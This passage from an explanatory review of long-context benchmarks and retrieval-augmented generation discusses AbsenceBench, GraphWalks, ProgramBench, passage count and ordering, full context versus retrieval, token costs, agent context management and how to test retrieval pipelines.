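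*TrajLong* (2026) tested further training on smaller open models. The training raised Qwen3-14B's score on OOLONG-synth from 52.2% to 58.5%. A version whose long-text training consisted of retrieval tasks reached 57.2%, so practice at search seems to help somewhat with counting and combining. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 12.5 points, but it gained 11 with ordinary fine-tuning and no long-text stage.

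A user who needed such a count could have a program send each message to a model separately and add up the labels, instead of asking for it in one pass. *LCM* (2026) gives a model a command that runs the same prompt on every item in a file, 16 at a time in its published example. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this approach would work for their artificial texts, but they argue that people who upload a large file usually ask their question directly and don't divide the task up first.

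Splitting the text also introduces errors. *Trained Agentic Context Management* trained an open model to divide the work among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On OOLONG-synth, mistakes in labelling the pieces and merging the results compounded as the texts grew longer. Ordinary code would avoid addition errors, but it can't easily merge pieces of conversations like those in *Critical Role*.

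### AbsenceBench: what has gone missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice omissions. It gives each model an original text and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, then asks the model to list the missing lines. The texts are poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. For poems, the prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks, "What lines did I miss?" For number sequences, the original might read 117, 121, 125, 129, and the copy might leave out 121.

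The test has 4,302 items, and the two texts together average only 5,000 tokens. The score is F1, so a model that simply copied out the whole original would get a low mark. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
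| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A short program could solve every item by comparing the texts line by line. Reasoning raised the average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 8 points and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 3, but it used about 8,000 extra tokens per item. Fu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models partly rebuild the original text as they look for the gaps.

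The researchers' explanation is that a deleted line has no key for attention to match. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Marking the gaps with a row of underscores also raised scores, but by less.

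This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The marker gives attention something to match, but it also shows the model how many gaps there are and which lines surround them, so the model no longer has to compare both texts in full. That information would help any method of finding the missing lines, including one that did not rely on attention to the gap. The models also still made many mistakes with the markers in place.

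In a second comparison, the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored nearly 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. But the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, so they stand out in a poem or a piece of code even to a reader who has never seen the original. Lines by the same poet would have made a fairer comparison, because the model would have had to check one text against the other, as it does for omissions.

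AbsenceBench provides little evidence of a limit on long inputs, because the models did badly on texts that fill a small part of their context windows. Scores were lower on longer poems, but at a fixed rate of omission, longer poems also contain more gaps. The test does show that a model in 2025 could pass a needle test and still be unable to check a document for omissions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 14.7 on AbsenceBench but had a perfect needle score at the same length.

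The result also matters when a language model judges a summary against a list of required points, because the judge has to notice which points are missing. In the Summary of a Haystack experiments, all three judges that were compared with human graders gave summaries too much credit for coverage. Trouble noticing missing points might be part of the reason, although neither study tested this.

### GraphWalks: following links through the window

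OpenAI introduced GraphWalks with GPT-4.1 in 2025. The input is a graph, which here means a list of one-way links between points. The list fills the context window, and the points are named with random strings of letters and digits. A simplified example with single-letter names has five links: A to B, A to C, B to D, C to D and C to E. A "parents" question asks which points link directly to D, and the answer is B and C. A breadth-first search question asks which points are a given number of steps from a starting point. The points two steps from A are D and E.

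Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, gives F1 scores at two lengths:

| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Breadth-first search, 256,000 | Breadth-first search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
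| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

All four models scored lower at the longer length, but the graph also grows with the input. A million tokens hold about four times as many links as 256,000, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

Both kinds of question use a graph of the same size, so comparing them helps somewhat. To name a point's parents, a model must find every link that leads to that point, which is close to a search with several needles. Breadth-first search requires a chain of such searches, each depending on the results of the one before. If a model followed each link correctly 97.5% of the time, it would reach a point five links away 88% of the time.

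Mythos 5 lost 2.5 points on the parents questions between the two lengths, but 11.7 on breadth-first search. It could still find nearly all the links to a given point at a million tokens, so its remaining errors probably come mostly from the chain of steps. GPT-5.5 lost 31.6 points on the parents questions and 28.3 on breadth-first search. It seems to have trouble even finding the links, which is better evidence of a limit on using long inputs. Opus 4.8 lost similar amounts on the two kinds of question, 16 and 18 points.

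The gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models is less certain. GPT-5.5's scores come from OpenAI, while Anthropic changed the scoring for its own models so that a correct empty answer earns full marks instead of zero. Anthropic also reworded the prompt to ask for points at exactly the stated distance rather than at any distance up to it. Both changes are reasonable, but they could raise the Claude scores. Outsiders also can't repeat the runs at the longer length through Anthropic's public interface, because those problems slightly exceed its million-token limit.

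In GraphWalks, a model has to check every link, since any might be relevant, but most don't affect the answer. In OOLONG's terms, the information is widely dispersed but the scope can be small. The test is therefore closer to a chained needle search than to counting complaints.

### ProgramBench in place of GraphWalks

Anthropic soon stopped reporting GraphWalks in its system cards. The long-context part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, contains only ProgramBench. In this test, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then check the new code. Opus 5 passed 83% of them after one session of up to a million tokens and 93% after five sessions, each starting with a fresh context.

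The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses ProgramBench again, with a different set-up. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%. Anthropic calls the test "a strong measure of long-context coding performance", partly because the tasks resemble its customers' work.

The resemblance is an advantage, but ProgramBench is hard to interpret as a test of reading. A failed test may mean that the model overlooked something it saw 600,000 tokens earlier, or that it couldn't work out how the program behaves. The model also chooses what to try and generates much of the material in its context window, so the experimenter doesn't control the content or its position. If the model loses track of a detail, it can consult notes it has taken or run the program again. A model that scores well can complete long programming projects, but it may not use everything in its context.

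### Needle scores and other long-text tasks

In HELMET, Yen and colleagues also compared synthetic tests with more realistic tasks, such as summarisation and answering questions from retrieved passages. Needle scores did not reliably predict performance on the realistic tasks. Scores on questions answered from retrieved passages were a better predictor. Scores on the different kinds of realistic task correlated only weakly with one another, so no single test could replace the rest.

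Part of the reason is that when nearly every model scores close to 100% on a test, the remaining differences are too small to predict anything. But a harder search test might not be a good predictor either, because a model can be excellent at search and poor at counting or noticing omissions.

### Separating length from the amount of work

OOLONG and GraphWalks both add work as they add text. A simple change to OOLONG would separate the two. It would compare a model's scores in three conditions:

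| Condition | Messages to judge | Total length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 130 | 8,000 |
| Short text in filler | 130 | 128,000 |
| Long text | 2,100 | 128,000 |

The drop from the first condition to the second would measure the effect of length, and the drop from the second to the third would measure the effect of having more to count. The same design would work for GraphWalks, with a small graph scattered through ordinary prose.

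Existing evidence suggests that the answer depends on the model. The 18 models that Chroma tested in 2025 became less accurate when only the surrounding text grew, so they would probably lose some accuracy between the first two conditions. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect eight-needle scores suggest that it would lose little there. If its accuracy still fell in the third condition, the cause would more likely be the number of judgements than the length of the text. People would also struggle to count spam among 2,100 messages in one reading without taking notes, and OOLONG reports no human score for comparison.

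## What the findings mean for passing retrieved text to a model

A developer who connects a language model to a document collection has to decide whether to send all the documents or search for relevant passages, and if searching, how many passages to send and in what order. Position tests settle only part of this, because a real search also returns wrong passages, which tend to look as if they answer the question.

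### How many passages

In their 2023 study, Liu and colleagues varied how many retrieved passages they gave the models. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3. The retriever was still finding answers it had missed in the first 20 passages, but the models made little use of them.

Each extra passage may contain the answer, but it may also be a distractor. Let $R(k)$ be the chance that at least one of $k$ passages contains the answer, and $U(k)$ the chance that the model then answers correctly. Leaving aside answers the model knows from training, its accuracy is

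$$A(k)=R(k)\,U(k)$$

Adding passages improves accuracy only while $R$ grows by a larger percentage than $U$ shrinks. Suppose going from 10 passages to 40 raises $R$ from 80% to 90% but lowers $U$ from 80% to 70%. Accuracy then falls from 64% to 63%, even though the search found the answer more often.

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) found with four models that how soon this happens depends on the retriever. The answer was among the top 40 passages for 90% of the questions with e5, which uses embeddings, and for 73% with BM25, which matches keywords. As passages were added, accuracy with e5 rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply, while accuracy with BM25 mostly kept rising or slipped only a little.

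To find out why, Jin and colleagues gave the models one passage with the answer and filled the rest of the input with wrong passages, which were either retrieved by e5 or BM25 or chosen at random. The wrong passages from e5 hurt performance most. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with wrong passages from the retrievers. A good retriever finds most of the answers in its first few passages, but the wrong passages it returns are therefore unusually misleading.

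Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), results were best with one or two passages from the strongest retriever and about three from a weaker one, while accuracy with BM25 was still rising at five. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) tested a Qwen model with a million-token window on up to 96 passages, about 11,000 tokens. Using more than 24 passages did not significantly improve coverage, and on one set of questions 48 passages did worse. Even 96 passages filled only about 1% of the window, so a lack of space can't explain these results.

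The best number also varies between models that use the same retriever. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) measured recall, the share of the correct findings that a model reported, on 17 scenarios:

| Chunks | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 40% | 46% |
| 3 | 72% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| 5 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 64% |
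| 7 | 94% | 89% | 81% | 68% |
| 14 | 94% | 89% | 78% | 64% |

When given a single chunk, GPT-5.2 did better than the other models, partly because Claude tended to reply "Not found" with so little information. Claude gained far more than GPT-5.2 from additional chunks. GPT-5.2's small drop at 14 chunks may not be due to distractors, because the largest scenario exceeded the GPT models' context limits at that setting.

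Questions about a whole book need much more text. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) cut long documents into pieces of at most 100 tokens and asked GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about them. With the best arrangement of the pieces, accuracy rose until the selection reached about 30,000 tokens, or at least 300 pieces. The documents averaged 184,000 tokens, so this selection still left out most of the text.

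### When an answer needs several passages

A retriever that usually finds one relevant passage can still fail to find all the passages a question requires. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* measured this with 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question depended on two to four facts from different articles. The researchers split the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

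They then ran three models on a sample of 50 questions with between 4 and 200 chunks. The models had to cite the lines that supported their answers. The table gives the results for two of them:

| Chunks | Questions with every fact retrieved | GPT-5: correct | GPT-5: correct and fully cited | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct and fully cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 34% | 42% | 26% |
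| 10 | 28% | 60% | 26% | 48% | 22% |
| 25 | 44% | 64% | 22% | 62% | 18% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 20% | 70% | 16% |
| 100 | 64% | 76% | 22% | 68% | 12% |
| 200 | 90% | 76% | 22% | 74% | 12% |

More chunks clearly produced more correct answers, even at 50 chunks and beyond. The decline in fully cited answers is harder to interpret. With four chunks, GPT-5 gave a correct and fully cited answer to 34% of the questions, although the retriever had found every fact for only 14%. This is possible because the answer key doesn't require a citation for a fact that the retriever missed, since the input has no line to cite for it. With fewer chunks, there is therefore less to cite. Part of the decline probably comes from this rule, and part from the difficulty of picking out the right lines in a longer text. The small number of questions also makes the decline harder to interpret, because each of the 50 questions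 is worth two percentage points.

If users mostly ask for single facts, five to ten passages from a good retriever is a reasonable starting point. That number would be a poor choice for questions that require combining several reports. For those, a second search based on the first results may work better than a longer list of passages.

### In what order

If a model neglects the middle of its input, the obvious remedy is to put the best passages at the ends. Jin and colleagues tested a simple rule for this. For $k$ passages ranked by relevance, the passage with rank $i$ goes to position

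$$\text{position}(i)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{i+1}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is odd}\\[2mm] k+1-\dfrac{i}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is even}\end{cases}$$

Ten passages then appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2. The researchers tried this ordering with two retrievers, two models and two sets of questions. It made almost no difference with few passages but consistently raised accuracy with many.

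Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found a reason why reordering a small selection of passages may achieve so little. They measured how distracting each wrong passage was by showing a model that passage alone, telling it to abstain if the answer was not there, and recording the probability that it answered anyway. For over 60% of the questions, the top ten passages from an embedding-based retriever included at least one wrong passage that scored above 80% on this measure. Such passages tend to rank near the top, so a rule that moves the best-ranked passages to favoured positions also moves the worst distractors there.

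Cuconasu and colleagues then compared five ways of arranging the top five passages. Two of them used the position preferences that the researchers had measured for each model. The table gives accuracy on 1,500 questions:

| Model | Best passage first | Best passage last | Random order | Best passages in favoured positions | Worst distractors in weak positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
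| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

No arrangement did significantly better than random order. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues, whose gains came from much larger selections. Improving the retriever helped far more. With Qwen2.5-7B and the best passage first, switching from plain BM25 to embeddings with a reranker raised accuracy from 51.2% to 68.5%.

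Passages from a single document work better in their original order than sorted by relevance. At 30,000 tokens, Laitenberger and colleagues got 93.1% accuracy with passages in document order and 87.8% with the same passages sorted by relevance. Document order keeps events in sequence and puts neighbouring passages back together. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) reports better answers from retrieved passages in document order than from the full text. The benefit probably doesn't extend to passages from unrelated documents, which have no common order.

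### Sorting by the model's own attention

Another approach uses the model to rank the documents. In attention sorting, a program measures how much attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, moves the documents that received the most to the end, and repeats this, typically five times. Because the repetition is slow, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether one round would be enough if they first subtracted or divided out the part of attention that depended only on position.

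They used two older models with seven billion parameters, each given about 28,000 tokens with one relevant document:

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction added nothing for the first model, because one round had already moved the relevant document almost to the end. For the second model, which strongly favoured recent text, it closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. Tang and colleagues tuned the correction on the same questions they used to test it, which should have made it look better than it was, so the negative result is fairly convincing for these two models. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments, and the human authors confirmed that the results came from code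 that had actually run.

Position bias was therefore not the only reason the second model needed several rounds. Moving a document changes the text before it, which changes how much attention the document receives, so a new round can correct mistakes that adjusting the old scores could not. Reordering may matter little for large models of 2026, because GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only about two points across positions.

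The position of the question also matters. When Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved it from the end of the prompt to the beginning in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Printing each document's identifier only before its text, instead of both before and after, lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.59. Both changes are easy to test in any pipeline.

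### The case for giving the model everything

Lee and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called LOFT to see whether long context windows could replace retrieval. For each set of questions they assembled a collection of passages that contained all the answers, and gave the whole collection to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The competing pipeline used the same model but sent it only the 40 passages that a specialised retriever ranked highest. These are the scores for collections of up to 128,000 tokens:

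| Question set | What the questions require | Whole collection | Top 40 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One fact | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TopiOCQA | Following a conversation | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| HotPotQA | Combining passages | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | Combining passages | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| QAMPARI | Listing many answers | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| QUEST | Listing many answers | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 0.52 |

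Lee and colleagues attribute the split to the kind of question. A model given the whole collection can reason from one passage to the next, whereas a single search may miss the second passage because it doesn't resemble the question. When the answer is a list, a retriever is good at collecting everything on the topic.

This explanation doesn't fit the largest gain, on Natural Questions. The retriever ranked the right passage first for 99% of those questions, so failed searches can't explain the pipeline's lower score. The prompts may be responsible, since the full-context prompt included worked examples and the researchers had chosen it by trying variants on practice questions. Each set had at most 100 test questions, so a gap of 0.05 is about five answers. The full-context scores dropped at a million tokens.

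In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, the full-context advantage looks much larger. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 86%, 82% and 78% of the news questions correctly with full articles, compared with 60%, 48% and 44% with ten retrieved chunks. But the full-context input had already been narrowed to the articles with the needed facts and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens, while the retriever had to search all 609 articles, or 1.2 million tokens. The researchers point out this mismatch. With 200 chunks, about 51,000 tokens, the gap shrank to between 8 and 12 points.

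Their second experiment is fairer because both methods drew on the same 11 research papers. On 38 answerable questions, all five models scored higher with the full papers than with three retrieved paragraphs, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions identified a paper by its first author or a few words of its title. A paragraph cut from a paper usually includes neither, so the search can't match it to the right paper. Restoring titles and abstracts around the retrieved paragraphs helped four of the five models. But three paragraphs is a very small selection, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

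Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, compared full manuals with retrieved passages on 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. GPT-5.4 mini and nano averaged 73.1% correct with all three manuals in the input and 65.4% with passages from an embedding search. The full manuals cost 26 times as much per question and gained one correct answer for about every 13 questions, so each additional correct answer cost an extra 325 times or so the price of one retrieval question. If a retrieval question costs a tenth of a cent, avoiding an error costs about 33 cents. That seems cheap for advice about an emergency stop but not for a shopping assistant.

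Full context also works better than retrieval on short texts. Laitenberger and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 91.2% of questions correctly when it received an entire document of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, more than with any retrieval method. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), whose questions depend on connections across long texts, retrieval generally lowered scores, and using fewer chunks lowered them more. The exception was texts above 256,000 tokens, where retrieving 64 or 128 chunks could help. The full-context method had to cut out the middle of these texts to make them fit.

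### The case for retrieval

A retriever can raise accuracy even when the whole text fits in the model's input, because it removes distractors. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) used the same model to retrieve text and to answer from it. They split the input into chunks of about 140 tokens and had the model process each one separately. A small trained module with under 500,000 parameters then compared the model's internal vectors for the question with those for each chunk. The model received the best-matching chunks as ordinary text.

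On NoLiMa, where question and needle share no words, selecting chunks this way raised the accuracy of the open model Nemotron-3-Nano at 128,000 tokens from 1.0% to 24.8%. Accuracy again rose and then fell as the number of selected chunks increased. On questions about texts of 256,000 words, a newer Nemotron model's F1 score rose from 50.0 to 54.7. The same model answered with and without selection, so it had been failing to use passages that it could use in a shorter input. Kinderman and colleagues chose tasks in which a few chunks hold the evidence, and selection would not help a model count complaints across a whole file.

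The strongest evidence from practical work comes from medicine. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 508 questions about 68 hospital patients. The median patient had 400 notes, and one had more than 9,000. The researchers measured fact recall, the share of facts in a doctor-approved answer that also appeared in the model's reply.

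One method filled the context window with the most recent notes, and another sent the 50 documents closest in meaning to the question, about 50,000 tokens in total. The second method matched or beat the first for every model and used 69% fewer tokens on average. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, it would save about $837 (86%) over the whole test, or roughly $1.65 per question. Recall rose most for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which gained 0.18.

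Many records were too long for any context window, and the first method left out the oldest notes, so this was not quite a test of retrieval against full context. Hospitals do, however, face this choice between recent notes and retrieval. Neither method was good enough to rely on alone. With recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 0.78, so it left out more than a fifth of the facts. Fabrication was rare. In a sample of replies, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the statements.

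Neither full context nor retrieval is better in every comparison, and *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) proposes letting the model choose between them for each question. The evidence favours full context when the text is short or the needed passages don't resemble the question, and retrieval when a few recognisable passages hold the answer or the collection exceeds the context window. None of the comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra. If its near-perfect needle scores carry over to ordinary documents, the main reason to retrieve from a text that fits its window will be cost.

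### What the extra text costs

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so passing the model one Summary of a Haystack collection of 93,000 tokens costs $0.93 per question. Passing it a selection of 15,000 tokens costs $0.15. A 300-word reply adds about two cents in either case, and more if the model reasons at length first.

Caching, the discount for reusing stored input, changes this comparison when many questions concern the same text. It works only if the text comes first and the question last, which also gave the better answers in LOFT. A retrieval pipeline gains less from caching because it selects different passages for each question. If $f$ is the cached price as a fraction of the normal one, the full collection costs no more than the selection when

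$$0.93f\le0.15,\qquad\text{so } f\le0.16$$

If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, for example, each repeated question about the full collection would cost 9.3 cents, less than the uncached selection. The first question still costs the full price or more, since OpenAI charges separately for writing to the cache. Caching therefore saves nothing for a user who asks only one question about each collection.

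OpenAI charges a higher rate for inputs above 272,000 tokens, and according to Willison (2026), Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens in March 2026. A collection of 93,000 tokens is below both thresholds, but one that exceeds either can cost disproportionately more.

Longer inputs also increase waiting time. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that, without caching, Gemini 1.5 Pro typically took about four seconds on 32,000 tokens, 12 seconds on 128,000 and 100 seconds on a million. Newer systems may be faster, but a user who expects an immediate reply has a reason to prefer a short input even if the price doesn't matter.

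### How deployed agents manage their context

An agent, a model that carries out a long task with tools, fills its window with the commands, test results, files and messages from its work. Many systems have dealt with this by compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary. Xia and colleagues also tried compaction on the haystacks. Each summary can drop details, and a later summary can't restore them. OpenAI gives the example of an agent's record of why an attempted fix failed. An agent that loses this detail may try the same fix again.

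OpenAI introduced another method in Codex, its programming agent, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for the original message if the notes leave out a requirement or a test result. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

This is retrieval applied to the agent's own history. Like any retrieval system, it can miss information, here when the model doesn't realise that it should search. The notes reduce this risk if they mention what the record contains. OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare the approach with compaction, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The approach suggests that retrieval is useful even for a model with near-perfect needle scores at up to a million tokens, because long tasks can exceed any context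 window.

Letting a model run its own searches doesn't guarantee better results. In the hospital study, Cahoon and colleagues also tried an agent that searched the record repeatedly and decided when to stop. Its fact recall was no better than with a single embedding search, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it was 0.08 lower than with the most recent notes alone. The agent may have stopped once it found a plausible answer, which would fit the study's most common fault, leaving facts out.

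### Testing a pipeline

Results differ so much between models and collections that a developer should measure these effects directly. In the tests by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost unaffected by position while Claude Haiku 4.5 was badly affected. A useful test set consists of real user questions, with a record of which passages hold each answer. Changing one thing at a time then shows where the pipeline loses accuracy:

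| What to vary | What to keep the same | What a drop in accuracy means |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right passage | The question and the set of passages | The model neglects some positions |
| Number of passages | The question and the retriever | New distractors outweigh newly found answers |
| Similarity of the distractors | The number of passages and the total length | The model confuses similar passages |
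| Retrieved passages or only the right ones | The question and the prompt | The search misses passages or adds harmful ones |

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tests distractors with a design that is easy to copy. Each input has 300 records, one of which holds the answer. The other 299 are about unrelated objects, about the same fictional world but not the question, or about people who share the right person's surname, in the same format as the correct record. The input length stays nearly constant, so a difference in accuracy must come mainly from how confusing the records are. A developer can make the test more realistic by using the retriever's wrong results as distractors.

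The test set also needs questions that the documents can't answer, with a separate score for them. In the experiment with 11 research papers, retrieval and full context appeared about equal when the researchers combined both kinds of question. The retrieval version refused to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, but its tendency to refuse raised its score on the unanswerable ones.

Small samples can easily mislead. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way with 50 questions and about four with 500. Using the same questions in every condition narrows the margin for comparisons, but 50 questions would still be too few to detect an effect of two or three points.

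Citations need their own scores, because a model can give a correct answer and point to the wrong source. With full articles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the 50 news questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every supporting line for only 8%. A developer should record both citation precision and citation recall. Sources that the retriever missed should count as missing, or a pipeline could improve its citation score by retrieving less. Asking for citations may also improve the answers. It raised accuracy on those questions from 68% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 82% to 86% for GPT-5, though Gemini 3 Flash fell from 80% to 78%.
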